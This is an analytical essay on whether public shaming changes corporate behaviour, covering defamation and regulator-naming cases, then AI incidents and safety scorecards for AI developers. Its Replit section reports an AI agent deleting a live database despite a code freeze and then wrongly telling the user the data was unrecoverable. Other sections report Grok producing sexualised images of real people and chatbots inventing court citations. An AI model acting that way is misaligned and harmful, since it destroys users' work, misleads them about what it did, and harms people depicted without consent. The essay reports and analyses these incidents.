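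The environmental scholar Jennifer Jacquet offers a more useful rule, which van Erp endorses. Shaming suits powerful offenders whom the law cannot reach, but it is out of proportion for shoplifters and drunk drivers, whom courts can punish. Taebi and Safari (2017), in *On Effectiveness and Legitimacy of ‘Shaming’ as a Strategy*, apply similar reasoning to multinational companies and climate change. Some governments are unwilling to limit a multinational's emissions because they compete for investment, and others depend too heavily on its revenue to try. Taebi and Safari argue that if voluntary pledges backed by public exposure are the only alternative, the approach is most defensible where it cuts emissions most effectively. They add that someone independent has to check the cuts, since companies would otherwise report selectively.

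On this view, whether shaming is fair depends partly on whether it works. A campaign that causes employees to lose their jobs without changing the company's conduct is hard to justify, however bad the conduct was.

### A senator's mock award in court

The best-known lawsuit over a mock award is *Hutchinson v. Proxmire*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1979. In 1975 Senator William Proxmire began giving a monthly Golden Fleece Award for wasteful public spending. An early award went to federal agencies that had funded Ronald Hutchinson, who studied aggression in monkeys, partly by measuring how they clenched their jaws. Proxmire wrote that Hutchinson had "made a monkey out of the American taxpayer", and repeated the attack in a press release and in newsletters. Hutchinson sued for defamation.

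Proxmire argued that the US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate. The Supreme Court ruled that this protection covered a speech in the Senate but not the press release or the newsletters. Proxmire also argued that Hutchinson was a public figure. In American law, a public figure has to prove that the accuser knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, which is very difficult. The court disagreed because Hutchinson had become well known mainly through the award, and people accused of defamation cannot create their own defence by making their target famous. The two men settled the following year, and Proxmire paid $10,000. He went on giving the awards until 1988.

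The ruling means that organisers of a mock award cannot assume that naming an obscure winner makes it a public figure. The case also shows who is likely to sue, since the agencies won the prize but the scientist took Proxmire to court. Naming the responsible people makes shaming more effective, if the Sears case is any guide, but it also increases the legal risk.

The legal risk of shaming a company varies by country. In England the accuser generally has to prove that a damaging factual statement is true, rather than the company having to prove it false. But since 2013 a company that trades for profit has had to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, it serious financial loss. Both English and American law give more protection to opinions based on true facts that the reader can see. A prize for "worst privacy record" is therefore safer if the organisers publish their sources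 next to it, as the German Big Brother Awards do.

### Naming companies under investigation

The FCA traditionally announced investigations of firms only in exceptional circumstances. In February 2024 it proposed naming firms under investigation whenever it judged this to be in the public interest. It argued that openness would deter misconduct and encourage witnesses to come forward.

Lawyers objected to the FCA naming firms under investigation because it needs very little evidence to open one. Kingsley Napley (2024), a law firm with clients in the industry, said that a named firm would suffer serious damage even if the regulator later cleared it, and that a small one might collapse. It also noted that the FCA had found only one foreign financial regulator, Singapore's, with a similar power. Senior managers of British financial firms appear on a public register, so people could easily work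 out who was responsible for a named firm. De Batz and Kočenda found that share prices fall sharply after allegations, which supports part of the objection, because early naming could impose much of the penalty before anyone had established the facts.

The FCA handled the opposition badly. Sixteen trade bodies asked the Chancellor to step in, and a House of Lords committee asked the regulator to pause. The day before the consultation closed, two FCA directors published an article headed "Why the FCA will name firms we are investigating", according to the law firm Freshfields. In November 2024 the FCA revised its plan and promised to consider how naming a firm would affect it. In February 2025 the committee published a report called *Naming and shaming: how not to regulate*, and its chairman, Michael Forsyth, described the FCA's attempts as "an abject failure", according to Hodge (2025).

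The FCA dropped the proposal in March 2025, and its revised enforcement guide, which Mondaq describes in *An end to naming and shaming*, took effect on 3 June. Early naming was never tested, so the retreat does not show that it would have failed to protect customers. The industry's objections to unproven accusations were reasonable, but firms also had an obvious interest in keeping investigations secret. As a compromise, the FCA can still describe suspected misconduct without naming anyone. That alerts other firms to what the regulator dislikes, but customers cannot tell whether their own firm is involved.

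The FCA also kept its power to name firms in exceptional circumstances, and soon used it. The Claims Protection Agency, a compensation claims firm, went to the High Court to stop the regulator from announcing an investigation into it. Mr Justice Fordham dismissed the challenge but kept the firm anonymous in the first part of the ruling, according to *CPAL v The Financial Conduct Authority* (Medvinskaia, Samuels and Sheridan, 2026). Gherson's *FCA ‘Name and Shame’ ruling* (2025) identifies consumer protection as the decisive factor. Caroline Black, a consultant at the law firm, suggested that companies under investigation might contact affected customers early to avoid a similar announcement. If they do, the threat of naming will have helped those customers without the FCA publishing anything.

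## What has public shaming changed at companies that deploy AI?

Public criticism has made companies fix particular AI systems, sometimes within days, but it has rarely made them give up the uses of AI that people objected to. Most of these companies are AI deployers, which use AI systems on customers, staff or the public. Others are AI developers, which build the systems, and a company can be both. The evidence ranges from a satirical prize with anonymous organisers to a 2019 study that compared companies named in an audit with companies the audit left out.

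### The AI Darwin Awards

The AI Darwin Awards, a website launched in 2025, mock reckless uses of AI. They take their name from an older, unaffiliated prize for people who die in absurd ways. According to Desmarais's *AI Darwin Awards to mock the year’s biggest failures in artificial intelligence*, a nominee must have shown "spectacular misjudgement" and ignored obvious warning signs. A blunder earns extra credit if it made headlines or needed an emergency response. The anonymous organisers say they are mocking careless users of AI rather than the technology. They scheduled a public vote for January 2026 and planned to announce the winners in February.

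To check a nomination, the organisers ask several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to rate the truth of the story out of ten. They then average the scores:

verified if (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n > 5

Scores of 9, 5 and 2 average 5.3, so a story can pass even if one chatbot rates it as probably false. The chatbots also rely on much the same news reports, so a mistake in those reports can get high scores from all of them.

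The nomination of McDonald's shows that a chatbot can pass a story that is broadly true but has details a company could fairly object to. According to Desmarais, McDonald's built a hiring chatbot that exposed 64 million people's data to hackers. But a supplier, Paradox.ai, built the chatbot, and Paradox says that only the two security researchers who reported the flaw got in. The German Big Brother jury, by contrast, publishes its sources next to each accusation.

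The judging also favours incidents that are well known. Gizmodo's *There’s Now a Darwin Awards to Celebrate the Worst AI Fails* (2025) lists how widely a story spread as one of the criteria, along with its effect on the public. At the time, the site had nine verified nominations, all of which had been in the news. An award judged this way will mostly go to companies that have already been publicly embarrassed.

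### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was 
testing it in a 12-day experiment when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to freeze the code. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not get the data back. Lemkin described this on X.

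On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion "unacceptable", promised Lemkin a refund and said the company would investigate, according to NDTV. He also said Replit would separate the development database from the live one and add what Fortune (2025) calls a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without letting it change anything.

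Replit first dealt with a cause of the deletion by separating test databases from live ones. Until then it had used one database for previewing, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so an agent's mistake in a test could destroy real records. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the company soon made the separation standard for new apps, in a test version. Another cause, according to Lemkin's own site, SaaStr, was that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it could not have told him how to recover. Lemkin called the changes "mega improvements", as SFist (2025) reports. They seem to have lasted, since Replit's documentation in 2026 still covered testing in a separate preview environment and restoring a live database to an earlier moment.

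Replit had good reasons to hurry. Lemkin was a customer, and his followers were the kind of people Replit hopes to sell to. Every other customer would want the same fix, and it would not reduce the company's revenue. The damage was also smaller than the headlines suggested, because the app was a demonstration. Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The AI Darwin Awards nominated Replit some weeks later, when there was little left for the nomination to change.

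### McDonald's hiring chatbot

About 90 percent of McDonald's franchisees use McHire, a recruitment site where a chatbot called Olivia collects applicants' details and gives them a personality test. Two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, investigated it after reading complaints on Reddit that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. They found a login page for staff at Paradox, the company that makes Olivia, and got in with "123456" as both username and password, which gave them control of a test restaurant. They could then open other people's applications by lowering the number that identified their own.

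According to the timeline in Carroll's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh), the pair reported the flaw to both companies at 5:46 pm on 30 June 2025. The password stopped working an hour and three quarters later, and Paradox confirmed the next evening that it had fixed the rest. The researchers published only after that. So the quickest repair by any AI Darwin nominee followed a private report, although the companies could expect the researchers to publish later, as is usual with software flaws.

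After the story broke, Paradox promised a rewards programme for people who report flaws and an easier way to contact its security team, according to SC Media's *McDonald’s ‘McHire’ chatbot records accessed via ‘123456’ password*. Carroll and Curry had found no address for reporting security problems and had resorted to emailing people at random. Paradox also said that most of the exposed records held no personal information, and that only five of those the researchers had opened contained details such as names and email addresses. The 64 million figure was an estimate based on the applicant number, which had reached 64,185,742.

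McDonald's blamed its supplier, Paradox, saying it was "disappointed by this unacceptable vulnerability from a third-party provider". A common difficulty with shaming a deployer is that the famous brand gets the attention but the supplier is at fault, so each can blame the other. Here the arrangement helped, because McDonald's, as a customer, could order Paradox to fix the problem at once, which the job applicants could not do.

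The exposure doesn't seem to have ruined Paradox's prospects either. On 21 August, about six weeks after the story broke, the software company Workday agreed to buy it for $1 billion in cash (Orrick, *AI-Powered Talent Acquisition*, 2025). Workday may have been negotiating for months, and it might have paid more without the scandal.

### Taco Bell's drive-through

Taco Bell has used AI to take drive-through orders since 2023. Customers complained of glitches and delays, and some felt uncomfortable talking to the system, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch*. Others played tricks on it. In one widely shared clip, a man orders 18,000 cups of water. In another, the system asks a customer what he wants to drink just after he orders a large Mountain Dew.

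On 28 August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Taco Bell was rethinking its AI system, then in more than 500 restaurants. Its digital chief, Dane Mathews, admitted that the system sometimes let him down. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that the company was leaning towards a mixture of AI and human staff. The nomination for an AI Darwin Award came later, and Gizmodo's description of the nomination cites the rethink.

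Less than a year later, in July 2026, Taco Bell announced that it was expanding its work with the voice AI company Omilia. Omilia's system was by then in over 890 American restaurants across 38 states, according to Restaurant Dive, nearly 80 percent more than the number using voice AI when the rollout was ridiculed. Taco Bell may have fixed some of the faults, since Restaurant Dive links the troubled rollout to a different system, which Taco Bell's parent company, Yum, developed with the chip maker Nvidia. But Omilia had also been supplying Taco Bell since 2023, so it's hard to tell how much of the expansion depended on better technology.

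Yum's chief legal officer, Erika Burkhardt, defended the system in October. She called the experience "a learning process" and said the system made jobs easier and staff more likely to stay. She was speaking for the company, and *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives no figures for staff turnover. If her claim is right, Taco Bell had a strong financial reason to tolerate some ridicule.

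Competitors weren't deterred either. In 2024, McDonald's ended a test of AI ordering with IBM after customers posted videos of absurd mistakes. Just over a month later, Taco Bell announced a larger rollout (Fortune, 2024). Wendy's, Dairy Queen and Zaxbys have since adopted similar systems, and McDonald's is returning to the technology. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) reports that the chain's new system will take orders, track stock and weigh bags before they leave the window, with an American rollout from 2027. The ridicule seems to have delayed the technology and perhaps improved it, but nothing suggests that fast-food chains came to regard using it as shameful.

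### Omnilert's gun detector

Omnilert sells software that scans security camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025 the software flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been holding a bag of Doritos. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him. The school district's security staff had already looked at the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know and had asked for help.

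Omnilert said that it regretted the incident but that the process had "functioned as intended". The district's superintendent similarly argued that the software is supposed to raise an alert for people to check. They had a point about the principal's mistake, but a system that sends frightened staff a picture of a supposed gun will sometimes lead to such mistakes. Neither Omnilert nor the superintendent promised in their statements to change the detector.

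News organisations around the world covered the story within days, so the company had heard the criticism before it could win any prize. This was the only one of the four cases in which the paying customer defended the product. The person harmed was a pupil, who had no say in choosing the school's security supplier.

### The Gender Shades audit

The most informative AI case is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces in photographs as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin tone.

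The services got between 6 and 12 percent of all the faces wrong, which sounds tolerable. But no service got more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men wrong, and all three did far worse on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's service, the most accurate, misclassified 20.8 percent of them. These women made up about 21 percent of the photographs, which allows a rough calculation:

share of all photographs that were darker-skinned women Microsoft got wrong = 0.21 × 20.8% ≈ 4.4%

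Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3 percent, but that figure doesn't show that darker-skinned women accounted for about 70 percent of the errors.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publishing, much as security researchers do with software flaws. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

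| Company | In the 2018 audit? | Error rate on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Microsoft cut its error rate by 93 percent, Megvii by 88 percent and IBM by about half. Microsoft said it did so partly by widening the range of faces in its training data, which is a substantive change.

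Regression to the mean is much less of a worry here than it was with spam. A face-analysis service gives almost the same answers when sent the same photographs twice, so a lucky month could not explain the improvement. The differences were also too large to be explained by the size of the sample. With about 270 darker-skinned women in the photographs, one extra mistake would raise the error rate by less than 0.4 percentage points.

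The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. The first audit didn't test their services, so we can't tell how much they had improved by August. They might have been worse a year earlier and improved just as quickly as the others. With two companies in one group and three in the other, a single company's research schedule could also make a large difference. The comparison does show that the unnamed companies, which had had six months to read about the audit, were still making mistakes at about the same rate as the named companies had before it.

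In the American workplace study, by contrast, neighbouring workplaces improved after OSHA named one of them. An employer who read about a fine knew that an inspector could visit next, but Amazon and Kairos had no reason to expect that anyone would test them. Buolamwini and Raji then tested them, and the follow-up became a second round of naming.

There are two further reasons for caution. The named companies knew which photographs the researchers would use, or at least what kind, so they could have improved more on that test than on the faces their customers sent. Companies' own tests may also overstate their progress. IBM tested its new version on similar photographs and announced an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, but the independent test in August found 17 percent, nearly five times as high. Differences in the settings might explain the gap.

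### Face recognition since the audit

Amazon disputed the follow-up, saying the researchers had tested face analysis, which guesses characteristics such as gender, and not face recognition, which matches a face to a person and is what police use. The distinction is real, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found a similar problem in face recognition in December 2019. Many of the 189 algorithms it tested were 10 to 100 times more likely to wrongly match two different people if they were Black or Asian than if they were white, although some of the most accurate showed little difference.

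In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon stopped police from using its service for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law regulated it. All three announcements came within a few days, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, at the height of the protests. The audits had given critics a well-documented reason to object, but the protests explain the timing. Two years later Microsoft also withdrew the feature that the first audit had tested, along with others that guessed people's age and emotions.

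Police forces kept using face recognition because other companies were willing to sell it. One was Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. The *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, and data protection authorities in Europe later fined it tens of millions of euros. It kept selling to American police, who wanted what the critics condemned, and the people in the photographs were not its customers.

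Wrongful arrests also continued. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after a false face-recognition match. The city changed its rules only in 2024, when it settled his lawsuit and agreed not to arrest people based on a face-recognition match alone.

The retailer Rite Aid gave in more quickly. It had installed face recognition in about 200 shops to spot suspected shoplifters. In July 2020 Reuters sent it the findings of an investigation showing that the cameras were more common in poorer and less white neighbourhoods. Before the story appeared, Rite Aid told Reuters that it had switched the system off. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, later said that false matches had led staff to follow shoppers, search them and call the police. In December 2023 it banned the company from using face recognition for security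 for five years. The publicity worked partly because the people Rite Aid was accusing were its own customers, who could shop elsewhere.

### Meta's chatbot and Grok's images

In August 2026, Meta won the Pwnie Award for "most epic fail" because its AI chatbot would, if an attacker asked, send a password reset for an Instagram account to an email address that did not belong to the account's owner. This Week in Security reports that hackers took over at least 20,000 accounts this way, that nobody from Meta came to accept the award, and that a spokesperson did not reply to a question about it. Thousands of stolen accounts already gave Meta a strong reason to fix the flaw, so the award could add little except embarrassment.

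The outcry over Grok was larger. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. In late December 2025, people began asking it to edit other people's photographs to show women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or wearing even less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group long in conflict with Musk, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

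Musk at first joked about the images. On 9 January xAI limited image-making through X to paying subscribers, but people could still do it for free in the Grok app. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims. Over the next three days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation. On 14 January California's attorney general also announced an investigation, and on the same day X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. But in early February Reuters reporters found that Grok would still often sexualise their photographs, even when they told it the person pictured did not consent.

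At first, public anger only led the company behind Grok to add a paywall. A stronger restriction followed within days of two national bans and a British investigation that could have ended in a large fine, and even then the company did less than it had announced. Campaigners and journalists still mattered, because governments would probably have acted more slowly without pictures and numbers on the front pages. Publicity seems to have worked mainly by drawing in officials who could block the product. The women in the photographs could not do that, and the complaints were not coming from Grok's paying users.

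### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes make up court decisions, and lawyers who don't check end up citing them. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for doing this in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. News outlets around the world reported the case. If exposure deterred lawyers, few or no such cases should have followed.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held close to 500 cases by October 2025 and passed 1,000 in 2026. In the spring of 2025 he was adding about two cases a week, and a few months later two or three a day.

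In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco sanctioned three lawyers from a large firm who had filed invented citations in an Alabama prison case. If fines and public embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She removed the lawyers from the case, referred them to the state bar, and ordered them to give her decision to their clients, opposing lawyers and the judges in all their other pending cases. She was still using publicity as a penalty, but directing it at the people whose opinion decides whether a lawyer gets work.

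The growth of the database is weaker evidence than she suggested. The number of recorded cases depends on several things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × chance that one contains an invention × chance that somebody notices and the court says so

If the first of these rose tenfold, and the third doubled because judges and opponents had learned to look, recorded cases would rise twentyfold unless lawyers became more careful. A rise of only tenfold would mean that the rate of inventions had halved. Better chatbots would also lower that rate. To separate their effect from that of shaming, a researcher could follow Johnson's approach and compare courts near a well-publicised sanction with courts where the local press missed it.

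Many of the people in the database also represented themselves, so they have no professional reputation to protect and a warning to lawyers would not reach them.

Consultants have more to lose because their clients can ask for their money back. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm charged a government department about A$440,000 for a report that cited academic work that did not exist. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references. In October Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee, and the department published a corrected version that disclosed the use of AI.

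### Share prices after AI incidents

Event studies are poorly suited to AI incidents. Replit, Paradox, Omnilert and xAI were all privately owned when the stories broke, so they had no share price to fall. McDonald's was publicly traded, but it was worth roughly $200 billion. If its shares move by about 1 percent on an ordinary day, a single story would have to cost the company around $4 billion before anyone could tell the loss from normal variation, which is more than anyone would expect a weak password in a supplier's test account to cost.

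Alphabet, Google's parent company, has had falls large enough to see. On 8 February 2023 its shares closed 7.4 percent lower after people noticed that an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error about a space telescope. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.1 percent that day. If we assume that Alphabet's shares usually move 1.1 times as much as the market:

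abnormal return = −7.4% − (1.1 × −1.1%) ≈ −6.2%

That comes to about $85 billion. Hardly any of it can be a penalty for the error itself, which harmed nobody. Microsoft had presented a version of its search engine with a built-in chatbot the day before, and investors were asking whether Google would lose its hold on web searches. The mistake made that fear more plausible. The shares fell again, by a little over 4 percent, on 26 February 2024. The same chatbot, by then renamed Gemini, had been ridiculed for producing historically absurd pictures, including racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google had stopped Gemini from making pictures of people four days earlier, so the ridicule changed the product before the market reacted.

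Both falls fit the idea that investors punish a company when they expect its own customers to be disappointed. But they are only two days, which people remember because the falls were so large. A proper study would need to include the many AI incidents after which share prices didn't move. It would also have to date each incident, which is difficult because many come to light in stages, first as complaints on social media and then in newspapers.

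### Customers and third parties

If companies respond to the people they do business with, the ones that harmed their own customers should have changed more than the ones that harmed third parties. The cases partly support this.

| Case | Who was harmed | What the company did | Who pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A customer | Separated test data from live data | The customer, in public |
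| Rite Aid | Shoppers | Switched the cameras off | Reporters, before publication |
| Deloitte | The client | Refunded part of the fee | An academic, then the press |
| Taco Bell | Customers, mildly | Slowed down, then expanded | Customers and viral videos |
| Paradox | Job applicants | Fixed the flaw in about a day | Researchers and McDonald's |
| Microsoft, IBM, Megvii | Mostly the people in photographs | Cut their error rates | Researchers |
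| Omnilert | A pupil | Defended the system | The press |
| xAI | People in photographs | Added restrictions in stages | Governments |

Omnilert and xAI, which harmed third parties, conceded least or last. Replit and Rite Aid were among the companies that quickly made concessions to customers, and both addressed the conduct that people had criticised. Customers' complaints don't always lead to concessions, as in Taco Bell's case. A muddled drinks order is a small harm, and customers who dislike the voice system can still buy the food.

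Paradox fits the pattern because its customer, McDonald's, took up the problem on behalf of the applicants. The face-analysis audit is the real exception. Most of the people it concerned had no contract with Microsoft, IBM or Megvii, yet the companies made large improvements. One reason may be that the fault was also a product defect, since businesses paying for face analysis want correct answers. The companies could also fix it without losing sales. Clearview's critics asked for a much harder change, since nearly everything the company sold depended on photographs it had taken without permission.

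Lawyers also pose a problem for the rule, but in the opposite direction. An invented citation hurts the lawyer's own client, and lawyers depend on their reputations more than most people do, yet they kept submitting invented citations. Carelessness may explain this better than indifference. Few lawyers mean to cite an invented case, and fear of exposure does little to make someone check a citation they don't realise could be false.

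## Has public criticism changed the safety practices of leading AI developers?

Public criticism has led leading AI developers to publish more about safety, reword some contracts and answer outsiders' questions. It has not stopped them from weakening the promises that would be most expensive to keep, such as pausing development if a model became too dangerous. Even the smaller changes are hard to credit to criticism alone, because new laws were requiring many of the same things.

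### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, has graded AI developers in an index since December 2024. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said at the time that the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. But the index works much like a shame list. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the third edition under a headline about Meta, DeepSeek and xAI getting "some of the worst grades possible".

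The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Staff gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Grades range from 0 points for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

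area score = average of the reviewers' grades

overall score = average of the six area scores

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | F | D | D− | Yes |
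| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F | No |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F | No |

Small changes in score mean little. OpenAI's latest score was 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3, so its apparent drop could come from one reviewer grading slightly more harshly. The indicators have also changed between editions. The latest edition added military use and the handling of serious incidents, which could lower a company's grade even if the company had changed nothing.

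Meta is the clearest case of a low scorer that improved. Reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework, a document setting out the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before the index gave it an F, Meta had promised governments that it would publish such a framework. The later improvements came as deadlines approached under European and American laws, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were expanding their frameworks at the same time.

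xAI went the other way, and this time it did not return the survey. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, so silence lowers a grade directly as well as leaving reviewers with less evidence. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't answer either. In December 2025 the institute had welcomed the participation of five companies as a win for transparency, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Five answered in 2026 as well, because Meta joined as xAI dropped out.

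The averaging also rewards paperwork. Suppose a company raised its information-sharing grade from D to B− by publishing documents and answering questions. Its overall score would rise by:

(2.7 − 1.0) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.28

That is nearly a full step on the scale, such as from C to C+, and the company would not have to change how it trains or tests any model.

### The pledges that went backwards

Although the grades were mostly rising, the companies were backing away from the promises that reviewers cared about most. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Some of the companies said they would pause only if competitors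 did too. Anthropic made its change in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will slow down or add safeguards.

Anthropic had come first in every edition of the index, but this did not keep it to the pledge. The index could also do little to penalize the change, since every rival scored lower. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, although reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and the institute urged the company to reverse course. No company scored above D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people.

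The developers have some fair complaints about the scoring. Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* in July 2025 that the index left out much of its safety work. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or discloses little about good ones, and that it has to take official reports as true. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The effect is probably small because there are 36 other indicators, but a company with a bad grade can easily cite it to dismiss the result.

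### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities run a narrower scorecard, which covers only what companies disclose about their foundation models, the large AI models that other products build on. They check for 100 pieces of information about a model, such as where the training data came from, how much computing power training took and how people use the finished model. The developer gets one point for each piece it has published.

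In the first edition, in 2023, even the best of ten companies scored only 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The researchers have scored six companies in every edition:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
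| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | about 40 |

The 21-point rise in 2024 is the best evidence that either scorecard had an effect by itself. That year the researchers asked developers to submit reports for scoring, and the developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 indicators each. These disclosures accounted for much of the rise.

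The gain did not last. Scores fell in 2025, partly because the researchers added indicators and raised the standard for several others, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But a harder test should lower every company's score, so it cannot easily explain why Meta and OpenAI went from the top of the six to the bottom. Stanford HAI links such changes to differences in companies' practices, including Meta's failure to publish a technical report on Llama 4, its flagship model. Refusal to take part does not explain the low scores either, since Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Meta and OpenAI among the seven companies that submitted reports, whereas the researchers had to write Anthropic's themselves.

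*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the big American developers finished in the middle, and suggests that they want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have no reason to lead. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each, which may have made a score in the thirties look respectable, much as one terrible network seemed to make others look better in the spam rankings. IBM scored 95. It sells mainly to large businesses, whose lawyers and auditors want documentation, so unlike Meta, it had a commercial reason to disclose information.

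Open-model developers disputed the index from the start. EleutherAI, a non-profit that gives its models away, objected in 2023 that many of the index's indicators measured business practices rather than openness and disadvantaged groups like itself.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Exposing one indefensible practice has changed company behaviour faster than grading companies on dozens of practices. On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and never to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be most of what they owned. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's shares, and had never used it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take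 the shares back. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it was releasing them from the promise, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

Little besides public criticism explains this change. OpenAI had used the terms for years, no regulator had ordered it to change them, and it dropped them within a week of the first article. The people who objected also had a great deal of bargaining power, because OpenAI competes for a small pool of researchers and two of its senior safety leaders had resigned that same week. If Altman was right that the company had never taken anyone's shares, the concession cost it almost nothing.

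It was still a substantive change, because critics could now speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking all AI developers to give up such agreements. The criticism of OpenAI also had some deterrent effect on other companies. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic had used similar clauses and backed down only after that criticism. The effect on Meta was weaker. Two years later, the index's evidence still included Meta's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, which undercut a whistleblowing policy that looked reasonable on paper.

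### Google's missing safety report

Google had also promised at the Seoul summit to be open about how it tests its strongest models. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. When reporters asked about the missing card, Google said the release was experimental. It published a six-page card on 16 April and a fuller report later that month.

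In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside bodies, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested the model. Google had published the missing documents months before the letter, so the letter could not have prompted their release, and the reporters deserve more credit than the politicians.

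Google was quicker to publish safety documents for Gemini 3, releasing a model card and a report on dangerous capabilities when the model launched in November 2025. But the European Union's AI Act had begun to require documentation from developers of general-purpose models that August, so the law may explain the improvement. Anyone who credits public criticism would need to check whether Google also improved in areas the law does not cover.

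### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public statement that says "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff. Researchers speak of recursive self-improvement when AI takes over the job of designing and training its own successors. The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), also described a "reckless attempt" to consolidate power.

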